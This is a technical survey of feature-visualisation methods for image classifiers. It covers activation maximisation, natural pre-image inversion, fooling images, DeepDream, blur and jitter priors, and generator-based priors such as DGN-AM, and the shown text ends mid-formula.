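# Feature visualisation of deep networks since the natural pre-image work of 2014–2016

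## What feature visualisation is, and what the natural pre-image work established

Feature visualisation is a family of methods that synthesise an input, usually an image, to show what part of a neural network responds to or what information it retains. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which take in a photograph and output a score for each category in a fixed list. The list is usually the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a public collection with more than a million labelled training photographs. A good classifier can tell one breed of dog from another, but its rule for doing so consists of millions of numbers that no person chose, and people can learn almost nothing by reading them.

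These networks work in layers, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. In a convolutional network, the type that dominated the field in the 2010s, a layer slides small filters across its input and records how strongly each filter matches at each position. The layer then sets negative results to zero and often keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, a step called max-pooling. In the last few layers, which are "fully connected", every output depends on the whole image. A neuron is one of these outputs, and a channel is one filter's outputs across all positions. *Unit* can mean either. A unit's *activation* is the number it outputs for a given image.

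Training sets the filter values, or weights. For each weight, the training procedure computes a gradient, which measures how much the network's error would change if that weight changed slightly. It then adjusts all the weights a little to reduce the error. Feature visualisation also uses gradients, but it keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels of an image. In *activation maximisation* by gradient ascent, a program starts from random noise, computes how each pixel affects the activation of a chosen unit, changes every pixel a little to increase that activation, and repeats.

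A simpler way to study a unit is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) lists the weaknesses of these *dataset examples*. If a unit responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, we can't tell from the picture whether it is responding to the bird or the branch. The top nine photographs may all show the same thing even though the unit responds to several, and the collection may not include the most informative image.

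A synthesised image avoids these problems but introduces a worse one, because unrestricted gradient ascent usually ends in high-frequency noise. Nguyen and colleagues show one such pattern that a classifier labels "bell pepper" but no human would. Researchers therefore steer the search towards natural-looking images with an *image prior*, which they implement through a penalty or operation called a *regulariser*. Every picture in this literature is thus shaped by both the network and the prior, and it is often hard to tell which of them produced a given detail.

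### The precursors

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) named activation maximisation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*. They searched for the input of a fixed overall magnitude that most activates a unit, rescaling the image after every step. Without this limit, the search could raise many activations by increasing the contrast. They trained small networks without labels, on either 28 × 28 pixel handwritten digits or 12 × 12 patches of natural images. They ran the search from nine random starting points per unit, and to their surprise most starts led to roughly the same pattern. With 20 × 20 patches, the search no longer settled on a single pattern, and they suspected that the method had worked earlier only because the data were so simple.

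Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, started instead from real photographs. They fed an image through a classifier, set all but one of the activations in a layer to zero, and ran the network's operations backwards to the pixels. Max-pooling cannot be undone exactly, so their "DeconvNet" recorded the position of each maximum during the forward pass and put the values back in those positions during the reverse pass. They did this for the nine strongest activations of each channel. The second layer responded to corners and colour edges, the third to textures such as mesh, the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to whole objects in varying poses. The nine photographs for one fifth-layer channel seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that the channel responded to the grass behind the objects.

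Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures to improve the leading classifier of the time. They saw that its first layer had hardly any filters for mid-sized detail and that its second layer contained sampling artefacts. They shrank the first-layer filters from 11 to 7 pixels and moved them in steps of 2 pixels instead of 4, and the new network's error was 1.7 percentage points lower than the original's.

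A crisp DeconvNet picture is weak evidence of what a network has learned. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018) reports applying the DeconvNet to an untrained network with random weights. When the network had a max-pooling layer, the DeconvNet still produced a recognisable picture of the cat in the input photograph, because the positions recorded during max-pooling hold enough information to redraw it. Zeiler and Fergus did have a separate check on their projections, though. When they covered the part of the photograph that appeared in a projection, the channel's activation fell sharply.

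Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought activation maximisation to ImageNet classifiers. They searched for the image $I$ that maximises

$$S_c(I) - \lambda \|I\|_2^2,$$

where $S_c$ is the network's score for class $c$ and the second term penalises extreme pixel values. They maximised the raw score and not the final probability, because a search can raise the probability of "goose" by making every other class less likely, without drawing a goose. The results showed recognisable parts of the class, several to an image. Simonyan and colleagues also proved that the DeconvNet's backward pass is nearly the same calculation as an ordinary gradient, differing only in how it treats negative values.

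### The natural pre-image framework

In mathematics a pre-image of an output is any input that the function sends to it. A classifier discards information, so each of its outputs has a great many pre-images, and most of them look like nothing. Aravindh Mahendran and Andrea Vedaldi, at Oxford, proposed to look only for the natural-looking ones. Their reason was that a classifier has only ever learned from photographs, so its behaviour elsewhere is essentially unspecified and of little interest. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, applied the idea to reconstruction only. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, turned it into a general framework. Write $\Phi(x)$ for the activations, or code, that an image $x$ produces in some layer. The method finds the image that minimises

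$$R_\alpha(x) + R_{TV^\beta}(x) + C\,\ell(\Phi(x), \Phi_0).$$

The first two terms are the image prior. The last is the loss, which measures how far the code is from having the desired property. $C$ weights the loss relative to the prior, so a larger $C$ makes the prior weaker.

The penalty $R_\alpha$ keeps pixels within a normal range. It divides the strength of each pixel's colour by a typical value $B$, raises the result to the power $\alpha$, and averages over the image. With $\alpha = 6$, a pixel at the typical value contributes 1 and a pixel at twice that value contributes 64, so the term penalises extreme colours far more than moderate ones. A hard limit also caps the strength at $2B$, but Mahendran and Vedaldi kept the softer penalty because pixels otherwise piled up at the limit.

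$R_{TV^\beta}$, the total-variation term, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$R_{TV^\beta}(x) \propto \sum_{u,v,k} \Big( (x_{v,u+1,k} - x_{v,u,k})^2 + (x_{v+1,u,k} - x_{v,u,k})^2 \Big)^{\beta/2},$$

where $v$ and $u$ index rows and columns and $k$ the colour channels. The standard choice is $\beta = 1$, and it fails here in an instructive way. Pooling and coarse filter steps make a code depend heavily on a sparse set of positions. Suppose that matching the code requires one such position to be 10 grey levels brighter than its surroundings. Along a line of pixels, with $\beta = 1$, a single jump of 10 costs 10, and ten steps of 1 also cost 10. In two dimensions the abrupt version is actually cheaper, because the change then runs around a smaller perimeter. The search duly fills the image with isolated dots, which Mahendran and Vedaldi call "spikes". With $\beta = 2$ the single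 jump costs 100 and the ten small steps still cost 10, so the change spreads out and the spikes disappear. The price is a blurrier image, since real edges are abrupt too.

The natural pre-image work also uses jitter, a regulariser taken from Google's 2015 "inceptionism" work. At every iteration, the program shifts the image by a few random pixels before feeding it to the network, without adding a penalty term. The early layers of a classifier sample the image coarsely, so the gradient is uneven from pixel to pixel. Random shifts average out this unevenness by placing each pixel at different positions on the sampling grid. For the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, the shifts are at most 3 pixels. Jitter produces crisper and larger structures, mostly in activation maximisation.

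What the method produces depends on the loss. For *inversion*, the target $\Phi_0$ is the code of a real photograph and the loss is the relative squared distance to it:

$$\ell = \frac{\|\Phi(x) - \Phi_0\|^2}{\|\Phi_0\|^2}.$$

The search begins from noise, so the code and the prior are its only sources of information about the photograph. Activation maximisation uses an inner product instead:

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{Z}\langle \Phi(x), \Phi_0 \rangle.$$

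Here $\Phi_0$ is 1 for the chosen unit and 0 for the rest, and $Z$ is a scaling constant. *Caricaturisation* uses the same inner product, but sets $\Phi_0$ to the positive part of a photograph's code and starts the search from that photograph. The search then exaggerates whatever the layer already responds to in the photograph.

Mahendran and Vedaldi scaled every term to be around 1 for a reasonable image, which let them keep nearly all settings the same across networks: $C = 1$, $\alpha = 6$, $\beta = 2$, $B = 80$, and 300 iterations of gradient descent. For inversion, however, they set $C$ by layer, from 300 in AlexNet's early layers down to 1 in the fully connected ones, and added 50 gentler iterations without jitter.

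### A two-pixel example

The effect of a prior is easiest to see in an image with two pixels, $a$ and $b$. Zero stands for average brightness and negative values are darker than average. Let the unit's activation be $3a - b$, so it responds to a bright first pixel and a dark second one. With a simple range penalty, the search maximises

$$3a - b - 0.5(a^2 + b^2).$$

Setting both derivatives to zero gives $3 - a = 0$ and $-1 - b = 0$, so $(a, b) = (3, -1)$. A viewer would see a light pixel next to a dark one and correctly conclude that the unit detects contrast.

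Subtracting a smoothness penalty, $(a - b)^2$, which is the total-variation term with $\beta = 2$, changes the conditions to $3 - a - 2(a - b) = 0$ and $-1 - b + 2(a - b) = 0$. The answer moves to $(1.4, 0.6)$, and the activation drops from 10 to 3.6. Both pixels are now brighter than average, so the same viewer would conclude that the unit responds to brightness in general, although raising $b$ always lowers the activation.

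Increasing $C$ would not help here, because it would multiply both pixels by the same factor and leave the second one with the wrong sign. That sign depends on the weight of the smoothness penalty relative to the range penalty, and it flips when the relative weight passes 0.25. Real networks are not linear and their images have tens of thousands of pixels, so nobody can read off the weight at which a pixel's sign flips, and the picture alone does not show whether the weight has passed that point.

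### What inversion found

Mahendran and Vedaldi first tested the method on HOG, a hand-designed description of images that records which way the edges run in each small cell. *HOGgles* (Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues, 2013) had already introduced a tool for inverting HOG, called HOGgle, and used it to show that many of an object detector's false alarms look much like true detections once converted to HOG. HOGgle learned to predict an image from its HOG code. Over 100 ImageNet photographs, the codes of its reconstructions differed from the target codes by 60.1% on average, against 36.6% for Mahendran and Vedaldi with $C = 100$. (Their 2014 paper scales the error differently and gives 66% and 28%.) The comparison somewhat favours the new method, which directly minimises the quantity being scored, and HOGgle was much faster, at 2 to 3 seconds per image against 60. Still, Vondrick and colleagues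 had tried direct optimisation and found it no better than HOGgle, so the choice of regulariser and the exact derivatives seem to have mattered.

The error also depends on the code. When Mahendran and Vedaldi changed HOG to divide each edge smoothly between neighbouring directions instead of assigning it to just one, the error fell to under 12%.

With a weak enough prior, the error in inverting AlexNet stayed between 10% and 20% even in the deepest layers, so despite its depth the network was not far harder to invert than HOG. The first few layers hold a nearly exact copy of the image, and the later layers before the fully connected ones preserve its details with increasing fuzziness. Reconstructions from the fully connected layers contain parts that resemble those of the original but sit in different places, sometimes with several copies of the object. Even the last layer, with one output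 per category, preserves something specific to the photograph. VGG-VD, a deeper classifier from Oxford, shows the same progression spread over more layers, and a monkey's eye reconstructed from one of its last layers came out about 20% larger than in the original.

Running the search again from different noise gives a different image with almost the same code. Mahendran and Vedaldi treat these differences as a finding because they show which changes the layer ignores. To check that the differences did not just come from failed optimisation, they inverted 24 photographs from 24 starting points each. Except at $C = 1$, the reconstruction errors for a given photograph varied by only about 0.02. In most cases, the network also gave the reconstruction the same label as the original more than 80% of the time, provided the prior had the right strength for the layer.

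### How much the prior contributes

That proviso matters a good deal. Mahendran and Vedaldi, in the 2014 paper, inverted AlexNet with smoothness penalties a hundredfold apart and measured the error in the code each time:

| Layer | Error, weakest prior | Error, strongest prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1st convolutional | 10.0% | 40.8% |
| 3rd convolutional | 14.5% | 25.6% |
| 5th convolutional | 12.6% | 25.7% |
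| 1st fully connected | 12.4% | 18.6% |
| Last (class scores) | 5.3% | 8.5% |

In the first layer, a strong prior makes the match much worse, so the code largely determines the image. In the last layer, the hundredfold change in the prior's strength worsens the match by about three percentage points. The code there is compatible with a very wide range of images, and the prior determines which one results. Mahendran and Vedaldi observed that with a much weaker prior, the deep inversions remained very accurate but barely resembled natural images. They chose the prior's strength for each layer partly by eye, because they thought the method should produce something visually meaningful.

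The reconstructions get fuzzier with depth, but this may come partly from the smoothness penalty and not from the network, because the published series uses a weak prior for early layers and a strong one for late layers. The rearranged and duplicated parts, such as the monkey's displaced eye, are better evidence about the network, because a preference for smoothness does not explain them. Similarly, Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute the large green areas in some deep inversions to the network, because their prior treats all colour channels alike.

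They also ran a small study with thirteen participants unfamiliar with this line of research. Participants saw pairs of reconstructions of the same photograph from the same layer, made with no prior, a weak one ($C = 100$) or a strong one ($C = 1$), and picked the image whose content was easier to understand. The study covered 25 photographs and four layers of AlexNet. Participants preferred having at least a weak prior to having none at every layer, and a strong prior was clearly better in the deepest layers. This is good evidence that priors make pictures easier to read. The study did not measure *faithfulness*, the degree to which a picture reflects what the network does on ordinary inputs, and the two-pixel example shows that a smoother picture can be more misleading.

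Shu (2026) bases a more recent criticism on the same ambiguity in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*. Shu argues that matching a code cannot identify one image, so the starting point, the regulariser and the path of the search determine the result. Shu instead traces a feature back through the network's computation on the original photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi knew that the answer was not unique, and they compared reconstructions from repeated runs. But these runs vary only the starting noise and share the same prior, so any bias the prior introduces is common to all the reconstructions, and comparing them will not reveal it.

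Other methods also support the broader finding that layers retain far more of the image than classification needs. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network to do the inversion and recovered colours and rough contours even from the predicted class probabilities. Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025), in *Readout Representation*, added noise to the codes before inverting them. In the lower layers of the classifier VGG19, codes that correlated only 0.3 with the original could still be inverted to images that correlated above 0.9 with the photograph. To check whether this was due to their image prior, which was stronger than total variation, they repeated the test on noisy pixels without the network. Recovery then tolerated much less noise, which suggests that the redundancy is mostly in the network's code.

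How much image information a network retains also depends on how it was trained. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) compared two related families of image encoders that differ only in their training objective. The encoders trained on image-based tasks kept significantly more image information than those trained by contrastive learning, in which a network learns to tell matching pairs of inputs from mismatched ones.

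### What activation maximisation and caricatures found

Inversion visualises a whole layer. Mahendran and Vedaldi also visualised single units, but the results were harder to interpret. In VGG-M, a relative of AlexNet, units in the first layer produced coloured edges and blobs, and from the third layer on the patterns became intricate. Some suggested objects or parts of objects, but most had no clear meaning. Mahendran and Vedaldi deliberately showed the first few units of each layer rather than a hand-picked selection. Different starting points sometimes produced variants of one theme for a single unit, such as four versions of a vehicle wheel.

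The units for whole categories were easier to interpret. For "tree frog" or "black swan", a viewer can find several parts of the animal, though they are fragmented and scrambled, much as in the deep inversions. Mahendran and Vedaldi conclude that these units are highly invariant to pose and occlusion. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the scrambling may also come from the search method, because a search that changes pixels one by one can increase the activation most easily by adding more local detail, whether or not the network has learned the overall shape.

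Caricatures of a fox photograph gave a rough idea of what different layers in VGG-M respond to. The first layers only saturated the colours. The second convolutional layer exaggerated long lines, the fourth round shapes, and the fifth the fox's head. The fully connected layers added extra fox heads to the background. Because a caricature amplifies many units together, it can show something recognisable where the individual units do not.

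Mahendran and Vedaldi suspected that networks generally spread information over many units, and that meaning may lie in combinations of activations. They proposed searching for meaningful combinations and checking them with pre-images. Later researchers have done much the same, with little change to the regularisers. *SALVE* (2025), for example, maximises features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few active features in a large learned list. Its regularisers are penalties on large pixel values and on total variation, plus random shifts, rotations and rescalings of the image.

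## 2015–2016: blur, jitter and other hand-made image priors

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) produced many images like the "bell pepper" noise, which mean nothing to a person but which a classifier assigns to a class with near certainty. They called these "fooling images". Over the next two years, several groups looked for simple rules that would keep the search away from such images.

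### Fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues bred most of their images with an evolutionary algorithm, which needs only the network's output, not its gradients. The program kept the best image found so far for every class. At each step it picked one of these images at random, altered it slightly and ran it through the classifier. If the altered image scored higher for any class than that class's current best, it replaced that image. In one version the program altered individual pixels. In the other, a small evolving function computed each pixel's colour from its coordinates, which favours symmetry and repetition. People had already used such functions to breed recognisable pictures by hand, and Nguyen and colleagues had hoped to do the same with their algorithm.

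The evolved images were mostly unrecognisable. Whether evolved pixel by pixel or with coordinate functions, they reached a median confidence of 99.99% on a classifier of handwritten digits within 200 generations. AlexNet was harder to fool with images evolved pixel by pixel. Their median confidence was 21.6% after 20,000 generations, although 45 of the 1,000 classes had an image scoring at least 99%. With coordinate functions, the median reached 88.1% after 5,000 generations. This is slightly higher than AlexNet's median of 86.7% on real photographs that it classifies correctly, so its confidence is a poor guide to whether an image looks like its class. Gradient ascent on the class probability also produced mostly unrecognisable images, with confidence reaching 99.99%.

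Many fooling images contain features of their class, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball". Nguyen and colleagues explain this by noting that a classifier learns how probable each label is for a given image, but not how probable the image itself is. Training therefore divides the whole space of possible images among the classes, and a class's region can include images far from any photograph.

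One remedy is to retrain the network with fooling images as an extra class. Fifteen rounds of this did not help the digit classifier. For the ImageNet network, retraining lowered the median confidence for newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable, human-bred pictures into the extra class, so it had probably learned to detect the drawing style.

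Fooling images are closely related to *adversarial examples*, photographs altered so slightly that a person sees no change but the classifier gives a different label. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues note that the same search tends to produce fooling images if it starts from noise and adversarial examples if it starts from a photograph. The classifier's sensitivity to tiny alterations seems to conflict with the evidence from inversion that early layers preserve an image almost exactly. Mahendran and Vedaldi suggest that the two are compatible because the noise needed to change the label is very unlikely to occur in natural images.

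### Where the noise comes from

In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues tentatively explain the excess of fine detail. In the first layer of their network, the five edge filters tuned to the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90, while the five tuned to the finest averaged 5.4. A later unit that uses both kinds may need much larger weights on the fine filters to balance the two. The gradient passes back through the same weights, so it changes fine detail more than coarse shapes.

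*Feature Visualization* (2017) points instead to the checkerboard pattern that coarse sampling leaves in the gradient, which jitter is meant to average out. Both causes could operate at once. The checkerboard pattern is hard to remove with a prior. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) reports that blurring combined with random shifts and rescaling worked best of the simple remedies tried, but that some of the pattern remained.

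### Blurring and clipping

Instead of adding a penalty, as total variation does, a program can modify the image directly. Nguyen and colleagues write the general update as

$$x_{t+1} = r(x_t) + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t},$$

where $a$ is the unit's activation, $\epsilon$ the step size and $r$ an operator that returns a slightly more regular version of the image, for instance a blurred one. The program regularises the current image and then adds the gradient step. Yosinski and colleagues apply $r$ after adding the gradient, so that even the last step gets smoothed. Either way, $r$ can be an operation that does not correspond to the gradient of any penalty.

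Blurring the image at every step holds back fine patterns much more than coarse ones, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose the gradient adds the same amount of contrast to a coarse pattern and a fine one at each step, and each blur keeps 99% of the coarse pattern's contrast but only 50% of the fine one's. Each pattern stops growing when the blur removes as much as the gradient adds, so the coarse pattern levels off at 100 steps' worth of gradient and the fine one at 2. Blurred visualisations lose real outlines because this happens whether the fine pattern is noise or the edge of a beak.

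Yosinski and colleagues combined blurring with three other operators. The first multiplies every pixel by a number slightly below 1, which keeps a few extreme pixels from dominating. The other two are kinds of clipping that clear the background. Nearly every pixel has some effect on the activation, so the search fills even irrelevant areas with patterns that raise it slightly. One kind of clipping sets the faintest pixels to zero, up to a chosen percentile, and the other sets to zero the pixels that contribute least to the activation. Measuring these contributions directly would take one pass through the network per pixel, so the program estimates each one by multiplying the pixel's value by its gradient and summing over the three colour channels.

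Each operator does damage when it is too strong. Shrinking the pixel values too much makes the search fail, and heavy clipping leaves only sparse outlines. Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of settings and chose four that complemented each other. For the "gorilla" unit, one combination gives smooth, coarse shapes, another gives fine texture, and another gives a few isolated regions. They recommend looking at all four pictures together, which is sensible because the unit is the same in each, so any differences come from the method.

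Making images more readable also reduced the activation they produced. In an appendix to the 2014 paper, Nguyen and colleagues had already tried applying a small blur at every step. A stronger blur made some pictures clearer, but many classes never reached 99% confidence.

### Inceptionism and DeepDream

Google's blog post *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015) generated pictures of single classes by requiring the image to share simple statistics with photographs, such as correlation between neighbouring pixels. One network's pictures of dumbbells all included a muscular arm. A preference for correlated pixels cannot produce an arm, so the arm is good evidence about the network, whose training images perhaps never showed a dumbbell without someone holding it.

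The method that Google released as *DeepDream* does not target a chosen unit. The program feeds a photograph to the network, picks a layer, and changes the photograph to increase the sum of the squares of that layer's activations:

$$\max_x \sum_i a_i(x)^2, \qquad \text{with gradient}\quad 2\sum_i a_i(x)\,\frac{\partial a_i(x)}{\partial x}.$$

DeepDream's gradient weights each unit's contribution by its current activation. A unit with an activation of 6 has three times the weight of a unit with an activation of 2, and a unit at zero has no influence. This is why DeepDream exaggerates what a layer already responds to. If part of a cloud weakly activates some bird-related units, the program makes that part slightly more bird-like, which raises those activations and gives them more weight in the next step. Mahendran and Vedaldi's caricatures work similarly but keep the weights fixed at the original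 photograph's activations, whereas DeepDream recomputes them at every step.

What DeepDream adds to a photograph depends on the chosen layer, the training data and the photograph itself. Lower layers add strokes and ornament, and higher ones add whole objects. A network trained mostly on animals turned clouds into animals, and horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas. DeepDream soon attracted artists, but its images reveal little about any one unit. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes DeepDream's output as what is "interesting to the network" and contrasts this with later pictures of individual neurons.

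This work produced two priors. Mahendran and Vedaldi adopted the first, jitter. The second is a multi-scale search, in which the program works on a small image first, then enlarges it and continues. The small image settles the broad layout and the later stages add detail. After each enlargement, however, the network's filters cover a smaller share of the picture, so the search can add new small objects inside the large ones. Mordvintsev and colleagues also zoomed in repeatedly on the program's output to produce an endless stream of scenes. The zooming helped shape these scenes, so their description of the ones grown from noise as "purely the result of the neural network" is too strong.

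Researchers disagree on how much jitter improves the images. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) reimplemented Mahendran and Vedaldi's method and, unlike them, found that total variation produced equally good images without jitter. They also found that blurring worked as well as total variation when they combined it with jitter and reduced the blur during the search. They judged both comparisons by eye. Jitter did not correct the colours or stop the same fragments from recurring across the image.

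### Real patches, blurred gradients and preserved edges

In *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015) swapped a photograph's colour channels and ran Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversion from there. The resulting images looked like pop art, yet their codes in AlexNet's last pooling layer differed from the original's by less than 1%. The code constrains overall colour so weakly that the search can stop at almost any palette. The green areas in deep inversions may therefore reflect the starting image and the path of the search as well as the network.

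Their remedy was a database of patches from real photographs. The program divides the image into overlapping patches, finds the most similar real patch for each, and adds a penalty for the difference. It then updates the image and repeats the process. Before comparing patches, it standardises the brightness and contrast of the whole image, because the strange colours would otherwise cause wrong matches.

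Over 100 photographs, the distance between the reconstruction and the original, divided by the original's magnitude, was 0.51 for the older method, 0.32 with the patch prior, and 0.45 when the older method started from the same patches. These figures measure how well the method recovers the photograph, not how well it shows what the network retains. Since the code hardly constrains colour, the better colours must come largely from the database. For class pictures, Wei and colleagues drew the patches from photographs of the class, so natural colours in those pictures are not evidence that the network learned them.

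Audun Øygard blurred the gradient instead of the image. After 300 steps of this blurring, the coarse pattern in the calculation above would have 297 steps' worth of contrast and the fine one 150. Fine detail grows more slowly but without limit, so an edge or consistent noise can become sharp if the gradient keeps supporting it. *Feature Visualization* questions whether blurring the gradient counts as a regulariser, because it changes the path the search takes but not which images are best. Øygard also enlarged the image in stages, and in *Peeking inside Convnets* (2016) extended the technique from whole classes to individual units.

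Mike Tyka, who co-wrote *Inceptionism*, acknowledged Øygard and Kyle McDonald as early users of blurring for class pictures, and replaced the blur with a bilateral filter in *Class visualization with bilateral filters* (2016). An ordinary blur averages each pixel with its neighbours. A bilateral filter gives less weight to neighbours of a very different colour, so it smooths a patch of skin without mixing in the sky behind it. But it cannot distinguish a real edge from equally strong noise, and *Feature Visualization* rates it only a slight improvement on blurring.

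### Units with several facets

A class unit often has to respond to images that have little in common. "Grocery store" covers both rows of fruit and a shopfront seen from the car park. Nguyen and colleagues call such units multifaceted. Starting the search from different noise images rarely reveals the facets. The results tend to look alike, probably because a prior smooths each noise image to a nearly uniform grey, so the searches start from almost the same place. The noise also doesn't favour any one facet, so different parts of the image may develop towards different facets, giving a pepper that is part red and part green.

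Wei and colleagues had already separated some facets by grouping a class's photographs and letting the gradient pass only through the units active in one group. Nguyen and colleagues changed the starting image instead. For each class they

1. computed the activations of about 1,300 training photographs in the second fully connected layer;
2. compressed these codes to two dimensions and divided them into ten clusters;
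3. averaged the 15 photographs nearest each cluster's centre;
4. ran activation maximisation from each blurry average.

The ten searches for "bell pepper" produced images of single red peppers, groups of yellow ones, and green ones on the plant. Those for "movie theater" produced rows of seats and the façade at night. For units inside the network, the method clustered the 1,000 photographs, out of 50,000, that activated each unit most. The first two layers showed no distinct facets, and the differences between facets grew from the third layer on.

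Nguyen and colleagues concluded that classifiers learn the global structure and context of objects, not just a few distinguishing details. The starting images make this hard to judge, because an average of 15 photographs already contains a typical layout and palette. But the search did more than sharpen its starting image. It drew a milk can smaller than the one in the average, and when it started from a blend of two photographs, it usually produced one facet or the other. The "ostrich" unit still produced ostriches when the search started from averages of other birds, or even of wild dogs and giraffes. The unit clearly determines much of the content, but a plausible background may be left over from the photographs.

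The method also does not show how many facets a unit has, since the researchers set the number at ten. It can miss facets too. Starting from stuffed peppers produced whole peppers, perhaps because the unit does not respond to the stuffing or because whole peppers are much more common in the training data. In the hidden fully connected layers, the method often failed to separate any facets. Turtles, scuba divers, sharks, bells and trucks all strongly activated one unit, but searches from very different averages all ended in something like a turtle with goggles. The unit might respond to underwater scenes, to a round outline, or to several unrelated things, and two methods for highlighting the responsible pixels did not establish which. *Feature Visualization* later judged the approach a limited success and added a term that makes several pictures of one unit differ from each other.

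### Whole objects stayed fragmented

By 2016 the hand-made priors had removed most of the noise and made local texture more natural, but the pictures still showed repeated or incomplete objects, such as several lighthouse tops in a picture of "beacon" or ostrich heads without bodies. Nguyen and colleagues tried to prevent this by smoothing the image heavily at the start of the search, which tends to produce one blurry object, and then sharpening the centre more than the edges. The resulting pictures had far fewer duplicates, but this method itself favours a single central object, so the pictures are not evidence that the network favours one too.

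The fragments are partly due to the network, not only the search. When the 2014 team removed some of the repeated elements from fooling images, the classifier's confidence often dropped slightly, so extra copies raise the score. But Yosinski and colleagues, using only simple priors, obtained beetles whose structure spanned more than 100 pixels of a 227-pixel-wide image. These results are compatible, because a unit can respond to a whole beetle and still respond more to several scattered parts. Yosinski and colleagues suspected that the priors had been too weak, and proposed replacing them with a model of natural images learned from data.

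## 2015–2017: generator networks as learned image priors

The learned image model that Yosinski and colleagues proposed came out of research on inversion. Dosovitskiy and Brox had built an inverse network that recovered colours from AlexNet's class probabilities. They gave it no hand-made prior, but it learned much about what photographs look like from training on pairs of codes and photographs. Within a year they were working with Anh Nguyen's group, using an improved version to generate images for single units.

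### Learning to invert a network

An inverse network turns a layer's code into an image in stages, each of which doubles the height and width of the network's internal grid and applies filters. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained one for each layer of AlexNet to minimise the squared pixel error $\|x - f(\phi)\|^2$, averaged over ImageNet, where $x$ is a photograph, $\phi$ its code and $f$ the network.

Many photographs have nearly the same code, but the network can output only one image for it. Suppose that, among the photographs sharing a code, a certain pixel has brightness 0 in half of them and 100 in the other half. Guessing either value gives an average squared error of 5,000, while guessing 50 gives 2,500. In general the best output is the average of all the photographs that fit the code:

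$$f(\phi_0) = \mathbb{E}[x \mid \phi = \phi_0].$$

Dosovitskiy and Brox call this the "expected pre-image". It is blurred only where the code does not determine the image's appearance, so the blur shows what information the layer discards. The method takes about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 seconds for Mahendran and Vedaldi's search.

The learned prior can supply information that the code lacks. Dosovitskiy and Brox computed HOG codes from greyscale versions of the photographs, and the inverse network still coloured most skies, grass and trees correctly. It occasionally got a colour wrong, and it left some areas grey.

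With AlexNet, the colour does come from the code. Recolouring a photograph of a red apple green or blue also changed the colour of the reconstruction from the last layer. The reconstruction depended little on the five largest class scores, so most of the information about the image lies in the small scores of the other classes. The colour result seems to conflict with the finding by Wei and colleagues that an image with swapped colours can have almost the same code. But a network that has learned how the codes of real photographs vary may be able to recover the colour from a difference of under 1%, which a search that only has to get close to the code can ignore.

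### Perceptual and adversarial losses

Pixel error is a poor measure of how similar two images look. If a black-and-white stripe pattern shifts by one stripe, its distance from the original is twice that of a plain grey square. Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), in *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, therefore trained the inverse network, now called a generator $G$, on three losses at once:

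$$\lambda_1 \|C(G(\phi)) - C(x)\|^2 \;-\; \lambda_2 \log D(G(\phi)) \;+\; \lambda_3 \|G(\phi) - x\|^2.$$

The first is a perceptual loss, which compares the features that a fixed network $C$ computes from the two images. These features change little when a detail moves slightly. The second is an adversarial loss, taken from generative adversarial networks (GANs). A network $D$ trains alongside the generator to distinguish generated images from photographs, and the generator trains to make $D$ classify its images as photographs. The third is the old pixel error.

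They then removed the losses in turn. The pixel error alone produced blurred images. Adding just the adversarial loss made the images sharp but showed different objects from those in the photograph, because any natural-looking image that roughly matches the blur satisfies both losses. Removing only the adversarial loss made the images very noisy. Removing only the pixel error did little harm beyond causing artefacts at the borders and making training less stable.

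The measured errors, however, do not favour the sharper images. For AlexNet's first fully connected layer, with 100% standing for the average distance between two different test photographs, they were:

| Method | Error in the image | Error in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient search (Mahendran and Vedaldi) | 80% | 19% |
| Generator, pixel error only | 46% | 79% |
| Generator, all three losses | 55% | 48% |

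The generator's images look much more like the photographs than the gradient search's images do, but the codes of the generator's images are more than twice as far from the target. This is a drawback if the aim is to show what the classifier encodes. However, Dosovitskiy and Brox point out that encoding and redrawing an image several times barely changes it, which suggests that the process preserves the features that matter to a viewer.

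### DGN-AM: searching over codes

Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, turned this generator into an image prior for activation maximisation. They call the method DGN-AM, for deep generator network activation maximisation. Its generator draws images from the 4,096 numbers in the first fully connected layer of CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet. To visualise a unit, the program

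1. starts from a random code $h$;
2. runs the generator to get an image, $G(h)$;
3. feeds the image to the network under study and reads the unit's activation, $a(G(h))$;
4. computes the gradient of the activation back through that network and then through the generator, to find how each number in the code affects it;
5. adjusts the code, leaves both networks unchanged, and repeats from step 2.

The search maximises

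$$a(G(h)) - \lambda \|h\|, \qquad \lambda = 0.005,$$

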